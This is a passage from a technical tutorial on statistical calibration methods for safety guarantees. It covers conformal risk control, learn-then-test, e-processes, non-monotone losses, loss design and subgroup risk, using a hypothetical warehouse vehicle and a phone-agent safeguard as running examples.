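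There is a similar reason to choose the settings of different modules together. Simeone and colleagues warn that AI applications calibrated separately can conflict when a network runs them at the same time. On a smaller scale, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated three settings of one object detector. The settings mainly affected how many objects it reported, which pixels it assigned to each object and how many class labels it gave, but each could also affect the error rates associated with the others. They therefore tested 6,250 combinations on 3,000 images and controlled three error rates at once. All three stayed within their limits on the remaining 2,000 images.

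Grids of this kind grow quickly with each added setting, and there is no obvious order in which to test them. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the calibration data to find an order. For the warehouse vehicle, with a grid of margins, speeds and replanning intervals, their method would work as follows:

1. Split the trips into two parts at random.
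2. On the first part, estimate the collision rate and the delivery time of every combination. Discard any combination if another is better on both. The rest form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.
3. Still using the first part, compute a p-value for each remaining combination and order them from smallest to largest, so that the likeliest to pass come first.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing in this order on the second part, with fresh p-values.
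5. Among the certified combinations, deploy the one with the shortest delivery time.

The second part was not used to choose the order, so the fixed-sequence guarantee holds even if the estimates from the first part are poor. However, splitting the trips leaves fewer for the tests that certify a setting.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried this on a language model that can save computation by dropping words from its input, skipping later layers or removing some of its internal components. Varying three thresholds gave 6,480 combinations. On five text-classification tasks, they minimized computation while limiting the loss of accuracy, with δ = 0.1. The combinations selected by Pareto testing needed less computation than those selected by the other valid methods on every task. On the task where they counted violations, the loss exceeded the limit more often than δ allows when they chose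 a combination directly from its estimated accuracy, and also when they tested each combination at the full level δ without a correction.

Some later methods relax the error criterion to certify more settings. Farzaneh and Simeone describe an extension of Pareto testing that limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of bad settings among those certified. This guarantee suits someone who wants a list of mostly good candidates. It is weaker support for a safety claim, because the operator deploys only one setting, usually the fastest or cheapest on the list, and that setting may be a bad one.

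### Testing as the trips come in

The p-values so far are valid only if the operator decides on the number of trips beforehand. If the operator instead checks the results as they arrive and stops as soon as the p-value is low enough, the chance of a false certification can exceed δ. For example, if the true collision rate is just above 1%, the chance of no collisions in the first 299 trips is almost 5%. An operator who would certify the vehicle at that point therefore has a chance of a false certification that is nearly δ, and every later look increases it.

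An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the operator stops. Farzaneh and Simeone explain it as a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and after each trip multiplies it by

1 + μ(α − L)

where L is the trip's loss and μ is the size of the bet, which must be between 0 and 1/(1 − α). If the true risk is above α, each factor has an expected value below 1, so the gambler's wealth shrinks on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator can certify the setting as soon as the wealth reaches 20, however often they have looked.

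With α = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, each safe trip multiplies the wealth by 1.005, and each collision roughly halves it. If there are no collisions, the wealth reaches 20 after 601 trips, and each collision before then adds about 137 safe trips to that total. With μ = 1, reaching 20 takes only 302 safe trips, but a single collision multiplies the wealth by 0.01, which takes about 463 safe trips to recover. The operator can adjust μ based on earlier trips, as long as each bet is fixed before its trip begins. Because this test lets the operator stop at any time, it tolerates fewer collisions than the exact test. With μ = 0.5, 999 trips are enough for certification if there are at most 2 collisions, compared with 4 for the exact test.

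Adaptive LTT, which Zecchin and co-workers proposed in 2024, runs one e-process for each candidate setting and uses the evidence so far to decide which setting to test next. It usually picks the uncertified setting with the largest e-process value, but occasionally picks one at random to avoid overlooking settings that started badly. To correct for testing multiple settings, the operator can use one over the highest value each e-process has reached as that setting's p-value, then apply any of the corrections above.

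This is useful when each test requires a whole run of the system, as it does for the vehicle. Farzaneh and Simeone tested 20 configurations of the wireless scheduler, one simulated episode at a time, with a maximum of 2,000 episodes and a Bonferroni correction. They measured the share of truly reliable configurations that each method certified. When adaptive LTT chose configurations at random a quarter of the time, it needed about 335 episodes to reach half the share that purely random selection had reached by the end. A poor selection rule would have slowed adaptive LTT down without invalidating its certificates.

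*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* covers the case where the operator keeps collecting trips and recalibrates the vehicle as they accumulate. It aims to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below α after every recalibration. A correction designed for one fixed n can't achieve this, because the risk will almost surely exceed α infinitely many times if the operator keeps recalibrating indefinitely.

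The method takes the smallest λ whose average calibration loss is at most α − γₙ, where γₙ is a safety allowance that shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n) as the number of trips n grows. The researchers prove that an allowance that shrinks faster would not be enough. Like CRC, the method requires a monotone loss.

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula's allowance exceeds α until there are 718 trips, so the vehicle has to stay parked until then. At 999 trips, the operator can accept a margin only if it led to no collisions. The formula becomes less conservative with more data. At 10,000 trips, the operator can accept up to 63 collisions, compared with 83 for an exact test at a fixed sample size and 99 for CRC.

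### Which guarantee suits one deployed system?

CRC's guarantee applies to the average over many repeated calibrations. For example, a manufacturer might calibrate vehicles separately at several hundred similar warehouses. Nearly half of the sites could have a collision rate above 1%, but the expected rate across all of them would be at most 1%. This is the relevant figure if the concern is the total number of injuries. CRC can also start with fewer trips. With α = 0.01, it needs 99 trips without a collision, whereas the exact test needs 299. Both numbers grow quickly for rarer hazards.

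The operator of a single warehouse who wants to claim that its vehicle hits someone on at most 1% of trips needs the kind of guarantee that LTT gives. But the 95% describes the procedure, meaning that at most 5% of calibration sets would lead the operator to certify a vehicle whose rate is above 1%. The operator can't tell from the data whether this set is one of them.

LTT's guarantee doesn't imply CRC's at the same α, because it allows the risk to exceed α by any amount with probability up to δ. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee alone implies only that the expected collision rate is below about 6%. Passing the exact test is much stronger evidence of safety than this worst case suggests, since a vehicle with a true collision rate of 2% would pass only about 1.5 times in 100,000.

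For a monotone loss that is either 0 or 1, the operator can make both claims. CRC with α = 0.005 and the exact test with α = 0.01 both accept up to 4 collisions in 999 trips. If the operator runs fixed-sequence testing from the largest margin down and deploys the smallest certified margin, the two methods select the same margin. The operator can then say that the expected collision rate is at most 0.5% and, with about 97% confidence, that this particular vehicle's rate is at most 1%.

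## What if more caution does not always reduce the hazard?

The guarantee of conformal risk control (CRC) assumes a monotone loss, meaning that a larger margin never turns a safe trip into a collision. Engineers can usually ensure this for a single module. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, gives each proposed action a risk score and executes it only if the score is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the safeguard executes a harmful action and 0 otherwise. A stricter threshold blocks more actions, so it can't increase the loss.

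That works because the loss scores one action at a time and takes everything before it as given. Over a whole trip, a different margin changes what happens next. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* notes that a planner may switch routes as the margin grows, so its loss need not fall. In the warehouse, larger boxes around obstacles may close off the direct aisle and send the vehicle across the busy loading area. If the vehicle brakes earlier for a pedestrian, a forklift may hit it from behind.

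Restricting the robot's options doesn't guarantee monotonicity either. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a larger margin can only remove control inputs, but the best remaining input may still lead to a worse state a few seconds later. The method calibrates its margin on the error in predicting a safety barrier, a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, rather than on collisions.

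### A four-trip example

Suppose there are four possible trips and four margins. A loss of 1 means a collision of any kind.

| Margin | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On trip 1, the smallest margin is too small. On trip 2, a margin of 0.4 m closes the direct aisle, and the vehicle hits someone on the detour. A margin of 0.6 m closes the detour too, so the vehicle waits. On trip 3, a margin of 0.6 m makes the vehicle brake early, and a forklift runs into it. On trip 4, a margin of 0.8 m leaves only a route past a blind corner.

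The operator sees three of the trips, in random order, and the fourth is the next trip. With α = 0.25, CRC requires (total loss + 1)/4 to be at most 0.25, so it picks the smallest margin at which none of the three observed trips ends in a collision. Suppose trip 3 is the next trip. Trip 1 ends in a collision at 0.2 m and trip 2 does at 0.4 m, so CRC picks 0.6 m, and the vehicle then collides on trip 3.

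Whichever trip comes last, the only margin that looks safe is the one at which that unseen trip ends in a collision. A collision is therefore certain, even though any margin fixed in advance would have met the 25% target.

Most of the CRC proof still holds here. It compares the operator's choice λ̂ with λ′, the smallest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. In the example, λ′ is 0.2 m, the expected loss there is 25%, and λ̂ is never smaller than λ′. The proof fails at its last step, which assumes that the next case's loss is no larger at λ̂ than at λ′. This assumption can fail for Trip 3, which is safe at 0.2 m but ends in a collision at 0.6 m.

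### How bad can it get?

In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when more caution does not always reduce the loss, CRC's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, the largest possible loss. In their counterexample, each case's loss at each setting is independently B with probability p and zero otherwise, except at the last setting, which is always safe. CRC picks the first setting where the calibration losses are low enough. With enough settings, at least one will meet this condition by luck, but the next case still has probability p of incurring the maximum loss there. Taking p close to 1 and adding enough settings brings the expected loss as close to B as desired.

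The extreme version needs an impractical number of settings. With 99 trips and α = 0.01, CRC accepts only a margin with no collisions. A margin with a 90% collision rate has a 1 in 10⁹⁹ chance of passing, so the example would need about 10⁹⁹ unrelated margins. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) reworks the counterexample to show how the risk depends on the number of settings. For a given p above α, the risk stays under control when n is large compared with the logarithm of the number of settings, and exceeds α when n is small compared with it.

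Milder failures need far fewer settings. Suppose there are 64 margins, each with a true collision rate of 3%, and outcomes at different margins are independent. With probability 96%, at least one margin gets through 99 trips without a collision, so the expected collision rate at CRC's choice is 2.9%, almost three times the target. With 999 trips, margins with a 3% rate would almost never pass, but if all 64 had a rate of 1.5%, at least one nearly always would.

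Real margins are less erratic than coin flips, since a trip at 0.50 m usually goes much like the same trip at 0.51 m. But an operator needs either a theorem that uses this regularity or a method that works without it. The monotone envelope and learn then test (LTT) give an exact bound at α, while stability bounds, the finite-grid bound and generalized CRC give α plus a slack term. An operator who knows the slack can compensate by setting a lower target, but only if the slack is smaller than α.

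### The monotone envelope

The simplest remedy replaces each trip's loss at a margin with its largest loss at that margin or any more cautious one:

L̃ᵢ(λ) = max of Lᵢ(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ

This new loss, the monotone envelope, can't rise as λ grows, so the operator can apply ordinary CRC to it. The envelope is never below the actual loss, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the expected loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues state this as a corollary of their main theorem. The corollary requires the same conditions as CRC except monotonicity, and its bound is exactly α for any n.

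In the four-trip example, the envelope looks like this:

| Margin | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Trip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If trip 4 is among the three observed trips, every margin fails and the vehicle stays parked. If trip 4 comes last, the operator picks 0.8 m and the vehicle collides. The next trip therefore ends in a collision with probability 1/4, which is exactly α, but the vehicle stays parked with probability 3/4.

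The envelope can be very cautious on larger problems too. Suppose that 5 of 999 trips end in a collision at each of 64 margins, with different trips colliding at each margin. Every margin has an observed collision rate of about 0.5%, below a 1% limit. But the envelope at the smallest margin counts all 320 trips that end in a collision at any margin. CRC allows at most 9, so only the largest margin passes, because the envelope at the second largest already counts 10. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the method is powerful only when the loss is nearly monotone.

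The envelope also takes more work to compute, because its value at one margin depends on how the same trip would have gone at every larger margin. In practice, the operator has to simulate the trip at those larger margins.

### Stability

In the 2026 paper on non-monotonic losses, Angelopoulos instead considers how much one case can affect the choice of setting. Each of n + 1 cases is left out in turn. The operator's rule chooses a setting from the remaining n, and the loss of the left-out case at that setting is recorded. A reference rule chooses a single setting from all n + 1 cases. The operator's rule is β-stable if, in expectation, the average loss of the left-out cases exceeds the average loss at the reference rule's setting by at most β.

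By the theorem, if the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − β, the operator's rule has an expected loss of at most α. In the proof, exchangeability makes the next case no different from any other left-out case, so its expected loss equals the expected average of the left-out losses. By β-stability, that expected average is at most β more than the reference rule's expected loss.

CRC has β = 0 for monotone losses. In the four-trip example, the left-out trip always ends in a collision, so the first average is 1. The reference rule picks 0.2 m, where the average is 0.25, so β is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

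The theorem is useful only if the operator can bound β. Angelopoulos proves that the excess over α shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the loss is bounded, the grid is finite, the cases are independent and there is a zero-loss fallback. With 999 trips, 64 margins and the fallback, the formula gives an excess of 7.4 percentage points.

Smooth losses do better. Suppose the loss of a single trip changes by at most K per metre of margin (mathematicians call such a loss K-Lipschitz), and the average loss falls through α with a slope of at least s per metre. The average must also stay clear of α at smaller margins, since otherwise removing one trip could move the choice a long way. The slack is then at most

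K / (s(n + 1))

which shrinks as 1/n. For rare hazards, however, s is usually small. If one trip's loss can fall from 1 to 0 over half a metre, K is 2. If the average falls from 3% to 1% over the same distance, s is 0.04. With 999 trips, the slack is 2/(0.04 × 1,000), or 5%, and the operator would need about 50,000 trips to bring it down to 0.1%.

A collision indicator doesn't qualify because it jumps between 0 and 1. Impact speed can also jump when the planner changes route.

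In experiments, Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the calibration data. For an image classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low, the estimate was 0.006 with 1,000 calibration images. For a polyp detector, with the fraction of wrongly marked pixels as the loss, it was about 0.00007 with 500 images. Ordinary CRC needed almost no correction in either case, even though neither loss was monotone. These results suggest that the counterexample is unusual, but there is no proof yet that the resampled estimate is reliable. A slack of 0.006 also hardly matters if α is 10%, but it is six times a target of 0.1%.

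### The finite-grid bound

Aldirawi, Li and Guo keep the ordinary CRC rule and calculate how much harm a search over m settings can do. At each setting, the observed average loss differs from the true risk by some error. CRC picks a setting with an observed average of at most α, so the true risk there is at most α plus the largest error at any of the m settings. The expected value of that largest error is at most

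D = B√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2√(2n ln(2m)))

and so the expected loss is at most α + D. The main term has order √(log m / n), so doubling the number of settings costs little, while halving the slack takes four times as many trips.

The bound needs independent cases, whereas the envelope needs only exchangeable ones. But the bound requires the fallback's risk to be at most α only on average, not on every trip. To get a bound of exactly α, the operator runs CRC at the lower level α − D. The fallback's risk must then also be at most α − D, which a parked vehicle satisfies.

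With 64 margins and the fallback, the slack for a collision indicator is:

| Trips | Slack D |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.54% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17% |

An operator with 1,000 trips and a 1% target can therefore claim only that the expected collision rate is at most 6.4%. The operator cannot compensate by lowering the target, because α − D is negative. D falls to 1% at about 30,000 trips and to 0.1% at about 3 million, so a target ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many trips.

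Like the simplest LTT p-value, the formula assumes the largest possible variance, which is far too pessimistic for a vehicle that rarely collides. Aldirawi and colleagues give a second version that uses the largest standard deviation at any setting, but the operator has to know a limit on the collision rates beforehand. If that limit is 2% at every margin, the slack with 999 trips falls from 5.4% to about 1.5%, which is still more than the 1% target.

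A better proof can't remove the slack from the CRC rule in general, because Aldirawi and colleagues construct losses for which the rule's risk exceeds α by an amount of order √(log m / n). In their construction, the last setting has a risk of exactly α and all the others are slightly worse, so any setting that passes before the last one does so by luck. Other selection rules might still do better.

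They also compared the remedies using an object detector on everyday photographs. The loss combined the fraction of objects missed with a penalty for reporting too many, so changing the threshold could raise or lower it. They calibrated on 2,500 images with α = 0.33 and tested on 800, over 3,000 random splits. Ordinary CRC's mean risk was close to the target, but its measured risk exceeded the target in about 48% of splits. The envelope reduced that figure to about 2% but raised the mean number of reported objects from 5.1 to 12.6. CRC at the level α − D exceeded the target in about 1% of splits and reported a mean of 8.7 objects.

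The last result is encouraging, but the exact guarantee probably didn't apply to it. The formula gives α − D ≈ 0.29, but the measured risk at the last setting was about 0.32, so the fallback wasn't safe enough.

### Generalized CRC

The envelope is so cautious because it takes the worst outcome for each trip separately. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the worst average instead. Its generalized CRC starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards less cautious ones as long as CRC's inequality holds, and keeps the last setting before the first failure. In the example with 5 collisions at each of 64 margins, the inequality holds everywhere, so the search reaches the smallest margin, whereas the envelope stopped at the largest.

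In the four-trip example, generalized CRC makes the same choices as the envelope and has the same 25% risk. In general, though, searching from the safe end doesn't guarantee that the risk meets the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues described a nearly identical rule in 2022 and proved that it meets the target as n goes to infinity, but left open whether it does for finite n. Prinster and colleagues show that it can miss the target. They construct three cases, each with losses of 0, B/2 or B at different settings, and set α to two thirds of B. Whichever case comes last, the rule picks a setting at which that case has a loss of B, so the expected loss is B, or 1.5α.

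Prinster and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The loss must be K-Lipschitz, and replacing one calibration case with another must move the chosen setting by at most ε on average. They describe this second property, replace-one stability, as generally easier to satisfy than the leave-one-out stability that Angelopoulos uses. The expected loss is then at most α + Kε. If K is 2 per metre and swapping one trip moves the margin by 1 cm on average, the slack Kε is 2%.

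An operator who knows K can also use an exact version. The operator adds an imaginary case with a loss of either 0 or B at every setting, measures how far the chosen setting moves, and multiplies that distance by K. The operator then runs the method at a level low enough that the level plus this product is at most α, which keeps the expected loss at or below α. A collision indicator has no finite K, so neither version covers it.

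Prinster and colleagues tested generalized CRC on a language model's answers to medical questions. A filter removed doubtful claims, and the loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. Generalized CRC kept the average of this fraction over 25 random splits at or below every target they tried. It also retained at least as many of the true claims as the envelope or LTT did, and often many more. Its advantage over the exact remedies is likely to be greatest in settings like this one, where the loss is a fraction and the targets are well above those for rare collisions.

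### Learn then test

LTT does not require monotonicity, and its high-probability guarantee at α has no slack term. It can also bound the expected loss, as CRC does, if the operator splits α into two parts. Suppose the target is 1%, and the operator tests margins at a risk level of 0.85% with δ = 0.0015. The chance that any certified margin has a collision rate above 0.85% is then at most 0.15%, and the loss in that case is at most 1. The expected collision rate is therefore at most 0.85% + 0.15% = 1%.

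With fixed-sequence testing, a margin needs at least 762 trips without a collision to pass. CRC needs 99 when the loss is monotone, so dropping that assumption takes nearly eight times as many trips. Fixed-sequence testing still needs far fewer than the 30,000 trips at which the finite-grid slack falls to 1%, because the exact binomial test doesn't assume the largest possible variance.

The envelope can reach the same 1% bound with only 99 trips, provided that none of them ends in a collision at the chosen margin or any larger one. An operator with a simulator can check this by repeating each trip at those margins. On a real warehouse floor, nobody can repeat a trip with the same people in the same places, so LTT is the exact method that remains.

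## What must the loss measure for its bound to be a safety claim?

The guarantees of conformal risk control (CRC) and learn then test (LTT) apply to whatever loss the operator chooses. An operator could calibrate the warehouse vehicle on how often it sounds its horn, and the bound would be just as valid. To make a claim about hazards, the operator has to decide what counts as one case, which events raise the loss, which cases go into the denominator, and whether an average is the right summary.

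### Frames, trips and years

Suppose a trip lasts five minutes and the camera records ten frames a second, which makes 3,000 frames per trip. The vehicle makes 5,000 trips a year, and contact with a person lasts about one second, or ten frames. A limit of 1% then allows very different numbers of collisions:

| Claim | Collisions allowed in an average year |
|---|---|
| Contact on at most 1% of frames | 15,000 |
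| A collision on at most 1% of trips | 50 |
| At most a 1% chance of any collision in a year | about 0.01 |

One per cent of the frames in a trip is 30 frames, or three collisions.

A limit on the chance of a collision per trip is easy to convert into a limit on the expected number per year. If each trip has at most a 1% chance of a collision, the expected number in a year of 5,000 trips is at most 50, even if collisions cluster on bad days. A high chance of a year without any collisions is harder to guarantee. If the operator bounds the yearly risk by adding up the chances for all 5,000 trips, it needs a limit of two in a million per trip to claim at most a 1% chance of any collision that year.

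The unit also determines n. Ten recorded trips contain 30,000 frames, but frames from one trip share the same light, layout and people. Suppose low sun blinds the camera throughout one trip in ten on average. The chance that none of the ten recorded trips is affected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, the operator would have 30,000 frames without a miss, and an exact test that treated them as independent would certify a miss rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, although the true rate is 10%. The procedure would therefore certify a bad system for about 35% of calibration sets, when it should do so for at most 5%. To avoid this, the operator can give each trip a single loss, such as the fraction of its frames with a miss, and use n = 10.

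*CORA*, the safeguard for phone agents, uses a single action as its unit. It puts each episode entirely in either the calibration set or the test set, which prevents leakage from near-duplicate steps. But its calibration rule still counts every step as a separate case, and steps from the same task resemble each other more than they resemble steps from a new task. The guarantee is therefore approximate. It also applies per action, so if each task takes 20 actions, a 1% limit allows harm on up to 20% of tasks.

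### Collisions, near misses and stand-ins

A collision indicator records the event the operator wants to prevent, but it is zero on almost every trip and has the same value whether a collision causes a bruise or a death. Operators may therefore prefer a loss that is nonzero more often or distinguishes degrees of harm.

One option is to count near misses, such as trips on which the vehicle passes within 0.5 m of a person at more than 1 m/s. If the definition also includes contact at any speed, every collision counts as a near miss, so a limit on near misses is also a limit on collisions. That limit may be loose, and operators will be tempted to tighten it by dividing by the observed ratio of near misses to collisions. Suppose that at a small margin, 2% of trips have a near miss and 0.04% have a collision, a ratio of 50 to 1. A larger margin mostly removes the mild near misses, in which the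 vehicle passed too close, and is less effective when people step out from between racks. Near misses might fall to 0.5% while collisions fall only to 0.03%. The old ratio would predict a collision rate of 0.01%, a third of the true rate.

The operator also needs to record near misses with something other than the vehicle's own detector. If the detector never saw the person, the vehicle's log will show no near miss.

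The loss can also weight harms by severity, say 0.01 for a scraped rack, 0.1 for a bruise and 1 for a serious injury. A limit of 0.001 on the average then allows a serious injury on one trip in a thousand, or a bruise on one in a hundred. The weights are value judgements, and the bound counts ten bruises the same as one serious injury. Large weights also raise the number of trips needed, because B must be at least as large as the loss from the worst harm.

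The weakest option is a loss that measures an internal stand-in for harm, such as the planner's own estimate of its clearance. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the stand-in raises an alarm plus the chance of harm without an alarm, and calibration limits only the first. When the detector misses a person, the planner's estimated clearance looks fine, so the loss is zero even on trips where that person is harmed.

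Human or automated judgements can have the same weakness. In *CORA*, annotators label each action from the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, without seeing what happened next. Harm that builds up over several individually harmless actions therefore goes unrecorded. In testing, a language model assigns the labels. The developers checked it against human labels, but for two of the three kinds of harm it is instructed to call an action safe if the evidence is insufficient, which probably makes the measured harm rate too low.

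### Deriving a loss from the behavior of the system

Sometimes the engineers need a loss for a single module, for instance to train a detector. They can still derive it from what the whole system does. Corso and colleagues, whose aircraft detector appeared earlier, did this in 2022 by working out how much each perception error would cost later on. For the warehouse vehicle, their method would work as follows:

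1. Replace the detector with a simple model of its errors, which gives the probability of each error in each state. A state might include the vehicle's speed and the distance to a person.
2. For each state and each possible error, use a model of the vehicle and its planner to calculate the distribution of future costs, assuming that later errors follow the error model.
3. Summarize this distribution as a risk ρ(s, ε) for error ε in state s. The summary can be the mean, or the average of the worst outcomes if the error model is uncertain.
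4. Train the detector to minimize its usual loss plus a multiple of ρ.
5. Collect extra training images from states where the worst error is much riskier than no error.

This scheme would give a lot of weight to missing a person 3 m ahead and almost none to missing a person behind the vehicle. The fifth step would also give little weight to missing a person 0.2 m ahead of a moving vehicle, when it is too late to stop.

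In the pendulum task, the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. For the aircraft detector, the risk term alone helped slightly, extra images from sensitive states cut near mid-air collisions by 33%, and the two together cut them by 37%. A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally. The test used 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoiding action. The 37% reduction therefore applies to near mid-air collisions during dangerous encounters, and the effect on actual collisions per flight could differ.

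Corso and colleagues state that their method gives no safety guarantee. An operator could calibrate a detector threshold with ρ as the loss, but the bound would then apply to a modelled loss that depends on the error model, the simulated dynamics and the planner, so engineers would have to recalculate ρ after changing the planner. The method also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current state, which rules out detectors that combine information over time. It makes more sense to train with ρ and then calibrate the finished vehicle on its trips, because the outcome of a trip includes whatever the model left out.

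### Harm per request and harm per action

A vehicle that can decline trips has two collision rates. One is the share of all requested trips on which the vehicle drives and hits someone, P(act and harm). The other is the share of driven trips on which it hits someone, P(harm given act). They are related by

P(act and harm) = P(act) × P(harm given act)

so a vehicle that often declines can have a low first rate and a high second one:

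| Requested trips driven | Collisions per requested trip | Collisions per driven trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 1% | 50% |

The first rate is enough to predict the number of injuries if the number of requests is fixed. The second rate matters to a worker standing next to a moving vehicle and to a manager who needs 1,000 deliveries. At a 10% acceptance rate, the manager has to make 10,000 requests, which would lead to about 100 collisions.

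CRC most naturally bounds harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, since declining more often can't raise that rate. *CORA* uses a loss of this kind. It explains a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the limit is 1% of all proposed actions. If the safeguard executed half of them, up to 2% of the executed actions could be harmful.

The developers measured both rates on 150 tasks designed to involve harm. Harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed steps. The rates were close because the safeguard executed most actions. When the developers added 150 harmless tasks with equal weight, the rates fell to 2.19% and 2.44%, although the agent and safeguard had not changed. Similarly, a warehouse operator could halve the vehicle's collision rate by adding an equal number of night trips through empty aisles.

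To limit the rate among driven trips, the operator needs P(act and harm) to be at most α × P(act). Angelopoulos gives a loss whose average is at most α exactly when this holds:

L = 1{act and harm} − α · 1{act} + α

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A collision costs 1, a safe trip costs 0 and a declined trip costs α. Declining a trip therefore uses exactly the allowance for that trip, and it can't make up for collisions on other trips.

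This loss isn't monotone, because declining a trip that would have been safe raises its loss from 0 to α. Suppose the vehicle drives ten trips and has one collision. If a stricter threshold makes it decline one of the safe trips, its collision rate rises from 10% to 11%. CRC's exact guarantee doesn't apply here, but Angelopoulos bounds the excess in the average loss by

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

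With the cases listed in order of the system's confidence, K is the largest number of places the chosen threshold moves when the operator leaves out one case. K tends to be small if the system's confidence predicts well which cases are safe.

With 999 trips, α = 1% and an average K of 5, the excess is about 0.99 percentage points. Converting this to a collision rate among driven trips means dividing it by the share of trips driven. If the vehicle drives 10% of requested trips, the excess becomes 9.9 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. The method did much better on the image classifier from the previous section, where accuracy on the answered images was just below the 90% target without any correction.

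Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use two settings instead. The first determines which cases the system accepts, and the second determines how cautiously it handles them. For the vehicle, these could be a confidence threshold and a margin. The operator chooses the threshold using the calibration trips and the next trip's features, but not its outcome. If the operator used only the calibration trips, the next trip would play no part in the choice and would no longer be exchangeable with the others. Including its features makes the accepted trips exchangeable with one another, so CRC bounds the expected loss among them.

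This gives an exact bound if the loss is monotone in the margin, but the operator has to recompute the settings for every new trip, and only accepted trips count as calibration cases. A 1% limit requires at least 99 accepted trips, or about 990 requests if the vehicle accepts 10%. Xu and colleagues also offer a version that reuses the same threshold and gives a high-probability guarantee.

LTT can also limit the collision rate among driven trips. For settings fixed in advance, the operator applies the exact test to those trips alone. Suppose a vehicle drives 100 of 999 requested trips and 4 end in a collision. It passes the test for a 1% limit per request with δ = 0.05, but its observed collision rate among driven trips is 4%. To certify a 1% limit among driven trips, it would need at least 299 driven trips with no collisions, or about 2,990 requests if it drives the same share of them.

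### Dangerous subgroups

As in the busy loading area, a low average can hide a dangerous group. If a group makes up a fraction g of all trips, a limit of α on the average allows a risk of up to α/g within the group. A 1% limit therefore allows a risk of up to 10% in a group that makes up a tenth of the trips.

Calibrating each group separately, as Aldirawi and Guo do, takes many trips. For a 1% limit, CRC needs at least 99 trips in every group, so the operator would have to record about 990 trips to get enough from the loading area. LTT needs at least 299 per group, or more if the claim must hold for all groups at once. With five groups, separate margins and δ = 0.05 divided equally, each group needs 459 trips without a collision.

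The operator also has to know which groups matter. Grouping trips by part of the warehouse will hide a danger that arises only at night on a wet floor. Dividing the trips more finely helps, but it leaves fewer trips in each group. Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every kind of trip, however specific. But Resende and colleagues and Luo and Zhou (2025), in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, both cite proofs that prediction sets can't offer useful coverage for every possible input without assumptions about the data. A finite sample may contain no example of a rare, dangerous kind of input, so the only safe response is to make the sets trivially large or, in the vehicle's case, to stay parked.

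Resende and colleagues therefore aim for approximately equal risk. Applied to the vehicle, their method has three steps:

1. On a separate set of trips, fit a model that predicts the collision risk at each margin from what the operator knows beforehand, such as the route and the time of day.
2. Choose a risk budget a, and give each trip the smallest margin at which its predicted risk is at most a.
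3. Use CRC to calibrate a instead of the margin.

A budget of 0.8% might give a margin of 0.2 m in a quiet aisle and 0.7 m in the loading area. Unlike the bound on the average, the bound for a particular kind of trip depends on the model's predictions. It is the budget plus the largest amount by which the model underestimates that trip's risk. If the model underestimates the risk in the loading area by up to one percentage point, the collision rate there could be as high as 1.8%. The operator can check for this without collecting more data by plotting the observed loss against the budget for each known group.

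In tests on eight tasks with a 10% target, the method had the lowest average worst-group risk on every task. When finding polyps in medical images, ordinary CRC missed 39% of the polyp pixels in the hardest group, and the new method missed 11%. On a letter-recognition task, the worst group's error rate fell from 29% to 18%, still well above the target. The method also needs extra data to fit the risk model.

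Luo and Zhou address the same problem in image segmentation, where CRC can leave some images with very high miss rates and others with rates near zero. Their method includes enough pixels to capture a fixed share of each image's total predicted probability, instead of applying the same pixel-probability threshold to every image. One version also groups similar images and gives each group its own threshold. This made miss rates more consistent across polyp images while keeping the average within its limit.

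### Heavy tails

Two systems with the same average loss can also cause different amounts of severe harm. Suppose the loss is a damage score from 0 to 1. Vehicle A causes damage of 0.1 on 10% of trips and vehicle B causes damage of 1 on 1% of trips, so both have an average loss of 0.01.

| Measure | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 95% quantile | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
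| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.1 | 1 |

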